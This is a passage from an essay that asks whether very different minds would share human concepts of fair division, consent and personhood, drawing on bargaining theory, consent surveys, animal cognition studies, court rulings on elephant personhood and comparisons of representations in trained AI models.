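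Real differences in power change the result more directly. Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard proposed in 2011 that equal division evolves when individuals can leave a bad partner for a better one and either could have been in the other's position, so that both have equally good alternatives. If one side has a better alternative, Nash's formula gives that side more. Someone who could get 40% of the cake's value without an agreement, while the other person would get nothing, receives 70%. Someone who could get 90% alone receives 95%. A mind that needed its partners so little would learn from bargaining to expect nearly everything, and bargaining alone would give it no reason to think of half as a fair share.

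## Consent and its nearest animal counterparts

Bargaining theory can predict what a strong party will get from a weak one, but not whether the weak party consented. A patient's consent allows a surgeon to perform an operation that would otherwise be an assault, though the operation itself is the same. Philosophers call the ability to change permissions and obligations in this way a normative power. Promising is another, since someone who promises to lend a friend their car takes on an obligation to do so. Pozen and Levinson (2026) quote the legal theorist Heidi Hurd, who says that consent "alters the obligations and permissions" that determine whether other people act rightly.

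Consent has this effect only under certain conditions. On the standard account, a person must consent knowingly, competently and freely. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) sets out this account before testing it on the public. Fraud undermines knowledge, severe drunkenness or dementia undermines competence, and threats undermine freedom.

### One blood test, five descriptions

Suppose that a nurse takes blood from a patient called Ruth. In each of these versions, Ruth's arm stays still while the needle goes in:

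- **Consent:** Ruth knows what the sample is for, knows that she can refuse, and tells the nurse to go ahead.
- **Assent only:** Ruth says yes and means it, but the nurse has told her that the sample is for a cholesterol test when it is for a drug test.
- **Compliance:** Ruth would like to refuse, but she holds out her arm because she thinks she has to.
- **Preference only:** Ruth wants the test and hopes someone will offer it. The nurse takes the blood while she is asleep, without having asked.
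- **Absence of resistance:** Ruth is under an anaesthetic for something else and knows nothing about the test.

The nurse has valid permission only in the first version. Consent also doesn't require a preference for the procedure itself, since Ruth could dread the needle and still consent. American rules for research on children reflect part of this. They define assent as a child's affirmative agreement, and a mere failure to object doesn't count.

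Even people find it hard to tell consent from compliance by watching. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, asked 209 people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over for a search. In the first of two studies, 100 of 103 did so. Most people in a separate group thought a reasonable person would refuse, and they overestimated how free that person would feel to say no.

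Police searches raise the same problem as the earlier example of the frightened patients, but on a larger scale. *How Psychology Could Change the Way We Understand Consent*, published in Behavioral Scientist, reports that the rate of "voluntary" consent to a police search can exceed 99%. If nearly everyone says yes, a mind that had to form the concept of consent by watching people would learn very little from a yes about who felt free to refuse.

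### In the mind or between people

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether consent is a mental state or a communication. Suppose Ruth has decided that the nurse may take her blood but hasn't told anyone. If consent is a mental state, the nurse who goes ahead without asking is reckless but has Ruth's consent. If it is a communication, the nurse doesn't have her consent until Ruth says or signals that she agrees.

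Hurd treats consent as a mental state, so a person's words are only evidence of it. This view fits the idea that consent matters because people should control what happens to their own bodies. Alan Wertheimer argued instead that consent must be expressed. One reason to think so is that consent changes other people's duties, and they should be able to find out when that happens, just as a promise isn't binding if nobody hears it. Sommers notes that jurisdictions also differ, with some requiring a state of mind and others an expression of it.

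Both views set demanding conditions for consent in other species. If consent is a communication, an animal needs a signal that others understand as giving permission. If it is a mental state, the animal needs an attitude about what another is allowed to do, which is more than wanting or tolerating something. A dog that likes having its ears scratched may have no idea that anyone needs its permission.

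### Play, possession and opting out

Play among dogs looks a little like consent. A dog that wants to play often bows, with its front legs down and its rear in the air. Marc Bekoff reported in 1995 that young dogs, wolves and coyotes tended to bow just before or after biting and shaking their heads, actions a partner could mistake for an attack. The partner often tolerates rough treatment that would otherwise start a fight, and it can end the game by yelping or walking away.

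But on Bekoff's account the bow comes from the animal that bites, whereas consent would have to come from the one that gets bitten. The bow could work simply by leading the partner to expect a harmless bite, which it has no reason to fight. In 2016, Sarah-Elizabeth Byosiere and colleagues studied adult pet dogs and found that bows mostly restarted play after a pause and did little to clarify bites. Walking away shows that an animal wants to stop, but if its partner then stops too, that may just be because it has lost its playmate.

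Many animals also leave alone what another animal already has. In 1978 Nick Davies reported that when male speckled wood butterflies competed for a patch of sunlight on a forest floor, the male already there won. If Davies removed that male and let another settle in the patch, the new male won when the first one returned. A rule such as "stay if you were here first, otherwise leave" would save both butterflies a fight, though later researchers have disputed whether it explains the contests. Either way, the butterflies could behave like this without any idea of a right to the patch.

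Male hamadryas baboons also seem to take a female's preference into account. Christian Bachmann and Hans Kummer found in 1980 that a male was more likely to try to take a female from another male if she had shown little preference for her current male. However, a female who prefers her current male is also harder to take and keep, so a rival could use her preference to predict his chances without treating it as permission or refusal. Respect for possession at most resembles the duty not to take what another animal has, which consent would lift. To find consent itself, researchers would need to see an owner lift that duty for one animal and not for another.

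Other researchers let animals choose what happens to them. In 2016 Cecilie Mejdell and colleagues reported training 23 horses to touch one of three boards, which meant "blanket on", "blanket off" or "no change". Their choices depended on the weather, so the horses were evidently communicating a preference. But the choices had an effect only because the trainers had decided to follow them, and to do the task a horse needs to learn only that touching a certain board brings a blanket.

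Gregory Berns trained dogs to lie still in a brain scanner without restraints and let them leave whenever they wanted. His team adapted a consent form meant for children, and the dogs' owners signed it. A dog's choice shows whether it prefers leaving or staying for the treats. Letting dogs leave is a good way to avoid frightening them, and it gives them something like a human volunteer's right to withdraw. The researchers treated leaving as a withdrawal of permission, but the dogs could behave the same way without representing permission at all.

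### What a test of permission would need

This research was not designed to test whether animals represent permissions, and none of it shows that they do. In a suitable test, an owner would permit one animal, but not another, to use something and then leave. If the owner stayed, the animals might respond only to the threat of attack. If the animals understood the permission, the one without it should hold back, or an onlooker should treat the two differently.

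Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, describe research with children in which one character protests when another plays with a toy. Children object to the protest if the toy's owner had given permission. From the age of three, they also infer who owns something from who gives or refuses permission to use it. These tests rely on speech, and no published experiment seems to have adapted them for animals.

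Permission can make a difference to apes only if they respect claims that nobody can enforce, and researchers have tested whether they do. In 2020 Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues gave pairs of great apes and pairs of children access to the same food. The children left their partner's share alone even when the partner couldn't immediately control it, whereas the apes often took everything. In 2012 Katrin Riedl and colleagues found that chimpanzees punished those who stole food from them but not those who stole from another chimpanzee.

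These are real negative results, because the apes had the opportunity and a reason to respect others' claims. They suggest that clever, sociable animals can manage without such claims, at least over food in captivity. They are weaker evidence about permission itself, which an ape might understand in play or grooming. Nobody has run an adequate test on species other than apes, so the lack of positive evidence for them should barely change anyone's confidence.

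### What people count as consent

If other minds did form a concept of consent, it would be hard to say whether their concept matched the human one, because people disagree with the standard account. Sommers asked 97 Americans about Marvin, who wants ankle surgery only if his insurance will pay. His doctor knows it won't but says it will, and Marvin agrees to the surgery. On a scale from 0 to 100, 66% of respondents rated his consent above 50, and 35% rated it 100. Most respondents also counted agreement obtained by deception as consent in cases about sex, police searches, medical research and contracts. A further survey of a nationally representative sample of 252 people gave similar results.

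Respondents were less sure in a second surgical case. A doctor fixes a patient's bunion while she is under anaesthetic for another operation, and he knows that she would refuse if she had to pay. Of 101 people, some read that she had refused, and the rest read that the doctor had got her to agree by lying about her insurance. The average consent rating was 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie. Respondents thought the doctor who lied deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes than the doctor who ignored her refusal, so they gave the deceived agreement some moral weight. Yet when they had to vote as jurors, 60% of those who read about the lie said that the doctor had committed battery, which the survey defined as intentionally touching someone without authorisation. Many people therefore count deceived agreement as consent, but their judgments vary from case to case and aren't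 always consistent.

People don't count every yes as consent. In one study, 111 people read about a woman who agreed to sleep with a man either because he lied about being married or because he threatened to reveal her secret. The average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat, although a separate group had judged the two acts about equally wrong. Some lies also undermine consent more than others. In one scenario from a study of 604 people, Brett volunteers for a medical examination in front of students. A lie about which part of his body the professor would examine reduced consent more than a lie about whether the students would learn anything, even though respondents thought the students' learning mattered more to Brett.

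Sommers concluded that, when judging consent, people ask whether a lie changes what the act is. The answer depends on how the act is described, so Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looked for an independent measure and tried two linguistic tests of how people mentally divide up an action. The "by" test, which concerns whether someone does one thing by doing another, predicted judgments of consent, but a test of what someone is "basically doing" did not. If she is right, a mind could apply the ordinary concept of consent to new lies only if it divided actions up as people do.

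Demaree-Cotton and Sommers tested whether people treat competence as a condition of consent. In their first study, 364 people read about someone who agreed to surgery, sex or a police search. They rated consent at 6.0 out of 7 when the person could make sound decisions and thought carefully, 6.4 when the person had the same ability but didn't think at all, and 4.8 when the person lacked the ability. A second study, with 384 people, gave similar results even when the person who failed to think made the wrong choice. So respondents cared mainly about whether someone could decide well, not whether they did. This ability is harder to observe than the decision, because a careless yes from a competent adult may sound the same as a yes from someone who isn't competent.

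The scores for incompetent people were still above the midpoint of 4 in both studies. They fell to 2.8 in a third, in which a hospital patient let an acquaintance sell her precious bracelet. Respondents were also asked whether the innocent buyer now owned it. 81% said yes if the patient had thought carefully, 57% if she could have but didn't, and 21% if strong medication had left her unable to. People evidently use consent to work out the rights of third parties, as the idea of a normative power implies. But the third study kept only 153 of its 303 participants, mostly because the others failed comprehension checks, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

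Not all philosophers accept the standard account either. *Informed consent, autonomy, false beliefs and ignorance* argues that neither false beliefs nor ignorance makes a person's decisions less autonomous.

Cross-cultural evidence is scarce. TUM School of Management (2026) summarises a study of lies in business negotiations in Germany, Italy and the United States. In all three countries, people often thought that lying about a product's availability or a rival offer was immoral but didn't justify cancelling the contract. They were more willing to cancel over lies about what the contract was for. This resembles Sommers's results, but the study covered remedies, not consent, and all three countries are wealthy and Western. It can't show whether people everywhere have the same concept of consent.

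### Boundaries and crossing them by agreement

The best reason to expect very different minds to share something like consent comes from the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), he argued that game theory and bargaining theory lack the concept of a boundary. His examples include a cell's membrane, a person's skin and a country's border, each of which separates an inside from an outside and controls what passes between them. The axioms of bargaining theory don't determine what each side gets if they fail to agree. Critch suggested that boundaries could help determine this. For example, a theorist could assume that each side would then stay out of the other's territory.

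This suggests an argument for convergence. Anything that survives for long has to maintain its internal order, and it usually knows better than outsiders what would damage it. If each agent controls what crosses its own boundary, they all avoid damaging fights and accidental harm but can still trade. Any agents that interact would then find it useful to represent boundaries and to cross them only by agreement, even if they had nothing else in common.

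The first half of this is plausible. A body's boundary is roughly the edge of an object, and most of what passes between inside and outside has to go through it. In a later part of the series, Critch defined boundaries mathematically in terms of this separation, which resembles the mediation condition for natural latents. The second half is weaker, because an animal can represent a boundary without respecting it, as a wolf does when it bites through a deer's skin. Crossing boundaries only by agreement is useful mainly among agents that can retaliate or need each other's cooperation.

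Even such agents might form a concept other than consent. A simple boundary variable would record whether a person opened the boundary by their own act, for instance by saying yes. The table compares this variable with the standard account of consent and with Sommers's results.

| Case | Opened by the person's own act? | Consent on the standard account? | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
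| Surgeon operates despite a refusal | No | No | 8 out of 100 |
| Surgeon lies about insurance | Yes | No | 42 out of 100 |
| Man threatens to reveal a secret | Yes | No | 31 out of 100 |
| Woman is too drunk to stand unaided | Yes | No | 3.9 out of 7 |

The variable matches the standard account only in the first case. Counting the surgeon's lie as a crossing, because the words enter through the patient's ears and change her beliefs, would not settle the deception case, since true statements do this too. The variable would have to depend on whether a statement is false, and then distinguish a lie about the cost from a lie about the surgeon's favourite football team. On the standard account, the difference between those lies depends on what matters to the patient.

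Some forms of duress are easier to handle. A robber with a gun threatens to cross a boundary, so the variable could ignore any agreement that such a threat produces. A blackmailer threatens only to talk, which counts as a crossing only if the victim's reputation has a boundary around it, and no physical barrier shows where that boundary should go. A baker who won't hand over a loaf without payment also attaches a consequence to refusing, but customers still consent to pay. The baker and the blackmailer differ in what they are entitled to demand, which is a moral question that the boundary was supposed to help answer.

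Other minds could probably detect incapacity, since noticing that a drunk person no longer acts on their usual aims helps predict what they will do. But impairment comes in degrees, and consent requires a cut-off. Many doctors set it according to what is at stake, so they may accept a confused patient's agreement to a blood test but not to heart surgery on the same afternoon. Another mind could set the same cut-off only if it knew how bad each mistake would be for the patient.

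## Personhood, animacy and moral standing

Of the four value-laden concepts, personhood looks the closest to a perceptual one. Newly hatched chicks already prefer things that move by themselves, and people move by themselves. A mind that can tell a beetle from a pebble may therefore seem well on the way to telling a person from a beetle. But there are at least five notions between "that thing moves by itself" and "that being has rights":

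- **Animate thing:** it moves and acts by itself.
- **Goal-directed agent:** it acts in order to bring something about.
- **Known individual:** it is this one in particular, the same one as yesterday.
- **Subject of experience:** it feels or perceives things from a point of view of its own.
- **Bearer of standing:** others owe it something for its own sake, and the law may give it rights.

Personhood is an especially strong form of moral standing. Many people think we owe it to mice not to torture them, but few think mice are persons.

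| Case | Animate thing | Goal-directed agent | Known individual | Subject of experience | Bearer of standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Yes | Yes, in a simple way | Rarely | Unknown | Disputed |
| Corporation | No | Yes, through its staff | Yes | No, on nearly every view | Has legal rights, but few people think it matters for its own sake |
| Newborn | Yes | Barely | Yes, to its family | Yes | Yes |
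| Patient in a vegetative state | Breathes and opens its eyes, but doesn't act on purpose | No outward sign | Yes | Usually no outward sign | Yes |
| Chatbot | No | Arguably | Unclear, since one model can hold thousands of conversations at once | Disputed | No legal rights; morally disputed |

A corporation can own property and sue people without being alive or feeling anything. A patient with no visible goals still has legal rights. A mind that ranked things by animacy and agency would put an ant above that patient, the opposite of how nearly all humans would rank them.

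Even the facts about a person's experience may be hidden from observers. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis, and her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers doing the same. She was probably aware, but her doctors owed her care and respect before anyone scanned her brain, so her moral standing can't have depended on the result.

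### Agents and individuals

There is good evidence that infants represent agents. In an experiment described in Spelke's *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), three-month-olds watched someone reach over a barrier and touch an object, which lit up. When the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer if the person still took the roundabout route, as if they expected a direct reach. They didn't react this way if the object had lit up without the hand touching it. By ten months, infants also expect an agent to prefer the goal it had worked harder to reach.

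Chimpanzees seem to distinguish goals from movements too. In 2004 Josep Call and colleagues found that chimpanzees lost patience sooner with a person who refused to give them food than with one who tried and failed. The chimpanzees got no food either way, so they were apparently responding to what the person was trying to do.

Many animals also recognise individuals. In 2009 Leanne Proops, Karen McComb and David Reby led one member of a herd past a horse and out of sight, then played a recorded call. The horse looked sooner and for longer if the call came from a different member of the herd. It evidently connected the first animal's appearance with its voice. Some paper wasps recognise one another's faces, which makes convergence more likely because they are such distant relatives of horses and humans.

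Recognising an individual is different from regarding it as a person. A commuter can pick out her own bicycle from hundreds without thinking she owes it anything, and a stranger whom nobody recognises is still a person.

### Spelke's social beings

Spelke's core system for social beings may seem to get closer to personhood. She proposes that infants represent people as individuals who experience attention and emotion, share these experiences with one another and form lasting relationships. Four-month-olds, for example, expect a character to approach another that it has imitated. In an experiment, twelve-month-olds each watched a parent imitate one of two puppets. When a voice then called the baby's name, the baby looked towards the imitated puppet. A stranger's imitation had no such effect.

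Some of the evidence comes from other primates. Infant apes and monkeys follow a person's gaze and imitate mouth movements. Six-week-old humans who have seen someone stick out their tongue may try to copy the gesture a day later, but only if they see the same person again. Rhesus macaques do the same.

Researchers disagree about whether newborns imitate, however. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly during their first nine weeks and found no convincing evidence that they do. Spelke accepts that imitation is hard to study, but considers the evidence that newborns copy mouth movements reproducible.

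Other critics doubt that the social system belongs with the systems for objects and number. Jenkin and Markson, in *Learning in the Social Being System*, argue that it depends more on learning, changes more during life and is less isolated from the rest of the mind, especially in how it represents social value. If they are right, experience most strongly shapes the part of the system closest to moral standing, so similar findings in infants and animals would be a poor guide to what a mind with different experiences would value.

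Kiley Hamlin makes the opposite criticism of Spelke in *Core morality?* (2023), arguing that young infants already understand social goals, such as helping. Spelke thinks that infants can't combine their systems for agents and social beings until about ten months, so a younger infant sees a person either as acting on things or as engaging with someone, but not both at once. She replies that infants who prefer a helper may just see it as a more effective agent. She also points out that pushing a climber uphill is praiseworthy if the aim is to help, but not if it is to get the climber out of the way, even though the movement looks the same. She concludes that moral evaluation probably emerges through learning. The large ManyBabies study found no preference for helpers, which gives Spelke's caution more weight.

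Even if Spelke's system exists in many species, it mainly tracks who is close to whom. A baby has good reason to care which puppet its mother likes, but personhood applies equally to people with no connection to the baby.

### What animals know about other minds

Animals may also represent what others can see or believe. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner let ravens learn to look through a peephole into the next room. Later, when the ravens heard another raven next door, they protected their hidden food more carefully if the peephole was open, but not if it was closed. They couldn't see the other raven, so they can't have been responding to the direction of its gaze.

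Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a similar result in great apes in 2019. Some apes had learned from experience that a barrier was opaque, and others that an identical-looking one was see-through. All then watched a film in which someone moved an object while another person was behind the barrier. Only the apes that believed the barrier was opaque tended to look towards where the person behind it would wrongly expect the object to be.

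Ravens and apes are only distantly related, so the ability to work out what others can see may have evolved twice. Ravens need this ability to outwit thieves, but they can do that without considering how a thief feels. The evidence that animals represent one another's pain, including the evidence from the trapped rats, is much more ambiguous.

Friendly behaviour towards something isn't good evidence of attributing experience to it either. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* argues that adults sometimes treat as a partner something they know has no mental life. Someone may thank a chatbot without believing that it feels appreciated. An animal that greets or plays with another may likewise be responding to it as a partner without attributing experience to it.

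There is no evidence that animals recognize moral standing, mostly because there is no established test for it. An animal may spare another because it likes or fears it, or because it dislikes the sound of its cries. To rule these out, a test would have to give the animal something to gain by harming a stranger that can't retaliate and shows no distress, such as one that is asleep. If the animal held back, experimenters would still have to exclude habit and lack of interest. Apes' failure to respect a partner's share of food when nobody can enforce it is weak evidence against their recognizing standing, since respecting property is only a small part of treating someone as a person.

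### How people attribute minds

Humans can answer direct questions about who has a mind. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports on 2,399 online surveys completed by 2,040 people. Respondents compared pairs drawn from 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dog, a man in a vegetative state, a dead woman, God and a robot. Each survey covered either one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain, or a personal judgment, such as which character it would be more painful to harm.

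The ratings of the 18 capacities fell along two dimensions. Experience covered 11 of them, including hunger, fear, pain and joy, and agency covered the other seven, including self-control, planning and thought. God, for example, scored high on agency and low on experience.

The two dimensions also mattered for different moral judgments:

| Judgment | Correlation with experience | Correlation with agency |
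|---|---|---|
| It would be more painful to harm this character | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| This character would deserve more punishment for causing a death | 0.22 | 0.82 |

People seem to protect those who can feel and blame those who can plan. Corporations fit this pattern. Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier reported in 2015 that people see corporations as able to think but not to feel, and feel anger at them as wrongdoers but little sympathy for them as victims. An observer who knew only that humans hold corporations responsible might wrongly infer that humans also worry about hurting them.

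The correlations don't show whether attributing feelings to a being makes people want to protect it, or whether people attribute feelings to beings they already want to protect. The comparison covers only 13 characters, and experience accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, while agency accounted for only 8%. The man in the vegetative state scored near the middle for experience. Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) takes such scores to mean that people disagree about whether he can feel, but individual respondents could also have been unsure.

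The typical respondent was about 30, white and Christian, with some college education. Kara Weisman and colleagues sought evidence from other cultures by questioning 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in China, Ghana, Thailand, the United States and Vanuatu. According to UMass Amherst, they asked whether things such as a rock, a mobile phone, a beetle, a child and a ghost could get hungry, remember things or feel love. In all five places, adults and children separated cognitive abilities, such as memory and thought, from bodily sensations, such as hunger and pain.

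People grouped emotions and social abilities with the body, with the mind or in a third category, depending on where they lived. Children resembled the adults around them most in how they separated body from mind, and least in how they understood emotions. Weisman and colleagues concluded that children may be predisposed to separate thinking from bodily experience, but have to learn the social and moral value of different parts of mental life. In Ghana, for instance, ideas about the mind reflected a need to protect one's inner life from malicious people, while in Vanuatu they reflected a need for social harmony.

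Gray and colleagues' experience dimension includes pride, embarrassment and joy as well as hunger and pain, but people in different places classify feelings like pride differently. The number of dimensions may also depend on which beings people are judging. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* found additional dimensions for social connection and for negative feelings when American adults judged the minds of infants and children.

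All humans therefore plausibly share the distinction between bodily feeling and thinking. It would also help any mind that had to predict animals' behaviour, since hunger and memory affect behaviour differently. But the distinction doesn't determine how much protection or blame anyone deserves.

### Locke and Dennett on persons

In a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, John Locke defined a person as a thinking, intelligent being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. He thought someone remains the same person for as long as the same consciousness continues. He also distinguished being a person from being human. He discussed a report of a parrot that could hold a rational conversation, and said it would be a very intelligent parrot, not a man.

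Daniel Dennett listed six conditions in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976). A person must:

1. be rational;
2. have states such as beliefs and desires;
3. be something that others treat as a person;
4. be able to treat others as persons in return;
5. be able to communicate in language;
6. be self-conscious.

The two accounts disagree most clearly about corporations and chatbots. Locke's account excludes a corporation because it has no consciousness. But a corporation meets several of Dennett's conditions, at least loosely, since people predict what it will do from its aims and negotiate with it. Peter French argued in 1979 that corporations are moral persons because their decision-making procedures give them intentions of their own. Whether a chatbot is a person on Locke's account depends on whether it is conscious, which nobody knows how to establish. Most of Dennett's conditions concern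 what a being can do and how others can deal with it, so a chatbot that converses well has a better claim to personhood on his account.

Neither Locke's account nor Dennett's makes an ant a person, and on a strict reading both exclude newborns and patients who have permanently lost consciousness. Yet nearly everyone thinks killing a newborn is terribly wrong. Either it is wrong for some reason other than newborns being persons, such as their being human or having a future, or these accounts leave out part of what people mean by "person". Either way, a mind that discovered Locke's or Dennett's concept by itself would still not know whom humans protect.

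Dennett didn't think his conditions could be a complete test of personhood. Beings meet them to different degrees, and he saw no way to set a threshold that wasn't arbitrary. His third condition also makes personhood depend partly on how others treat a being. Both points make it harder to see how the world alone could determine which beings are persons, although a very different mind might well form concepts of rationality, communication and self-consciousness.

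### An elephant in court

Courts have to set a boundary for personhood. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, asked a New York court to release an elephant called Happy from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary. It relied on habeas corpus, a procedure for freeing people from unlawful imprisonment. Happy was already well known to psychologists from an experiment published in 2006, in which she repeatedly touched a mark on her own head that she could see only in a mirror. Many researchers take this behavior as a sign of self-recognition.

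New York's highest court rejected the request for habeas corpus in 2022. DiFiore (2022), writing for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, called it "essentially undisputed" that elephants have self-awareness, long-term memory, empathy and significant emotional responses. But she held that such abilities don't qualify a being for habeas corpus, which protects humans "because they are humans". The vote was five to two, according to the New York Law Journal's *New York Court of Appeals Roundup* (2022).

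DiFiore also argued that legal persons can usually take on duties as well as rights, and elephants can't. Newborns and patients in a vegetative state can't either, but DiFiore answered that the human species has this capacity. That answer protects every human, but only by judging individuals by the abilities of their species, and the dissenters could reasonably ask why an elephant shouldn't be judged by her own abilities. Corporations do have duties, but DiFiore noted that they can't use habeas corpus because nobody can hold a corporation in custody.

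Judge Rowan Wilson would have weighed the value of keeping Happy confined against the value of releasing her. E&E News quotes his view that "the rights we confer on others define who we are as a society". Judge Jenny Rivera's dissent emphasised Happy's abilities and autonomy. All the judges had the same expert evidence about elephants' minds.

The judges disagreed about more than what a person is. DiFiore worried about the consequences for farming, medical research and pet ownership, and thought the legislature should decide the question. She also accepted that elephants deserve care and compassion, so she denied Happy legal personhood without denying her all moral standing. Colorado's supreme court ruled similarly in 2025, deciding 6–0 against releasing five elephants, according to the ABA Journal. The court said its decision didn't depend on its regard for the animals.

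Other courts have reached the opposite result. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia, described her as a nonhuman legal person and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary. The differences between elephants and chimpanzees probably do not explain why one court recognised a person and the other did not. An alien zoologist could know everything about both animals and still need to study the law, and the people who made it, to predict either ruling.

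## What trained AI systems show about perceptual and value-laden concepts

AI systems are the closest available substitute for the alien zoologist. They share no ancestor with people, so they can't have inherited a concept from one, but they could have copied it, since the best-known systems learned mostly from human-written text. Systems that learned only from images or video are cleaner test cases.

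### Systems trained without language

In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a model that Meta trained to predict hidden parts of videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one of which was physically impossible, for example because an object went behind a screen and had vanished when the screen came down. They counted an answer as correct if the model's predictions were further off for the impossible clip, much as psychologists treat longer looking as a sign of an infant's surprise. V-JEPA was right 98% of the time on one set of clips, where guessing would score 50%, but only 62% on another. It did poorly on gravity and solidity when the answer depended on an earlier clip, such as one showing that a container had no bottom. Models that predicted individual pixels scored close to chance, so the result depends on how a system learns as well as what it watches.

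Unlike a newly hatched chick, V-JEPA had to learn object permanence from its training videos, so it counts as a new case of a system acquiring the concept.

The evidence on number is harder to interpret. In 2019 Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder found that about a tenth of the units in the last visual layer of a network trained only to classify photographs were tuned to particular numbers of dots, like the number neurons in crows. Using these units, the network could classify two displays as having the same or different numbers of dots with about 80% accuracy. But in 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found similar units in untrained networks. If the wiring of a visual network produces number units without training, finding them in a trained network is weak evidence that learning to predict the world gives a mind the concept of number.

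On animacy, Stefania Bracci and colleagues reported in 2019 that image classifiers, like people when asked, grouped a cow-shaped mug with other mugs rather than with cows. But the classifiers had learned categories that people supplied. Networks have done worse when animacy means acting for a goal. In 2023 Gala Stojnić and colleagues showed infants and several neural networks the same animations of simple shapes. The infants expected a shape to keep pursuing the object it had pursued before. The networks mostly failed to predict this, even though they had trained on thousands of similar animations.

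Nobody seems to have tested a model like V-JEPA, trained without labels or text, for a value-laden concept, for example by looking for a variable that tracks whether a character is badly off or got less than its share, so such models don't yet provide evidence either way. The closest attempt may be a network that Manasi Malik and Leyla Isik described in 2023, which classified interactions between animated shapes as friendly, neutral or hostile. Its classifications resembled people's, but it had learned from examples that people had labelled.

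### Do different models represent the world alike?

Other researchers compare whole models instead of testing for one concept at a time. A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and things it treats as similar get similar lists. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave three reasons to expect convergence: few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find them, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

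Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they used an image model to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared on both lists. The overlap was greater for stronger language models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more pictures to choose from. The overlap for one pair of models fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pictures to 0.8% with 15 million. When a collection contains only a few cars, both models pick the same ones because nothing closer is available. When it contains thousands, the image model picks cars seen from the same angle and the language model picks captions about the same make of car. An overlap of 0.8% is still far above chance for a collection that large, and pairs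 of image models continued to agree with each other. But Koepke and colleagues concluded that image and language models share broad categories and arrange the things within each category differently. They also found that agreement between image and language models levels off for recent language models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified another flaw in the measurements. Larger networks can score as more alike even when their embeddings are unrelated. Their embeddings are longer lists of numbers, which produce more accidental similarity, and their additional layers give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings between items many times to see what scores chance alone would produce. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the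 overall arrangement of items disappeared. The models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

This contrast has no obvious interpretation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two sorts of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Koepke and colleagues add that the ten nearest neighbours out of about 1,000 items roughly make up a category, so the remaining agreement may also be coarse.

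Coarse agreement between models may be enough to show that they share the concept "car" or "animal", but it is weak evidence that they share the concept of consent. A blood test is a medical procedure whether Ruth agrees to it or merely complies. Two models could both classify it that way even if only one of them distinguished permission from compliance.

### Shared representations of dragons

Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that their shared concepts reflect the structure of the world. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, separate five claims that discussions of the Platonic hypothesis tend to run together:

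1. Embeddings from different languages and media have a common structure.
2. The amount of common structure is growing.
3. The common structure represents the world accurately.
4. It is becoming more accurate.
5. It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

Ramidi and Scharp defend the first claim, reject the fifth and take no position on the rest. Koepke and Gröger mostly dispute the second claim and how detailed the structure in the first one is.

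Ramidi and Scharp use dragons in one argument against the fifth claim. The word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in an English embedding, the same is true of the Portuguese equivalents, and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of snakes and monsters. The models represent dragons similarly because people tell similar stories about them, not because any model has detected one. Similar representations of "fair" in an English and a Portuguese model could have the same explanation. Ramidi and Scharp also note that many philosophers doubt that words like "good" and "ought" describe the world at all, and that many of those who think such words do describe it believe goodness depends on more basic facts.

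### What text teaches best

Evidence from language models suggests that value-laden concepts are not harder than perceptual ones for every kind of mind. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared ratings of about 4,400 words by people and by language models. The models matched people best on features that don't depend on the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. They did worse on sensory features, such as how much people experience a thing by smell, and worst on movement, such as how much people use their feet to deal with it. Models also trained on images did better on visual features.

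Language models have some perceptual concepts. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. The judgments of people and of two AI models could each be summarised with 66 dimensions, and one of the models' dimensions separated animals from other things.

Xu's result is probably because people write constantly about what they like, fear and admire, but rarely describe what their fingers do when they pick a flower. How easily a learner acquires a concept therefore depends on the evidence it gets. This counts against the idea that evaluative concepts are hard for every learner. However, pleasantness is much simpler than fairness or consent, and the models learned about it from people, who feel pleasure themselves.

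### Good deeds and good grammar

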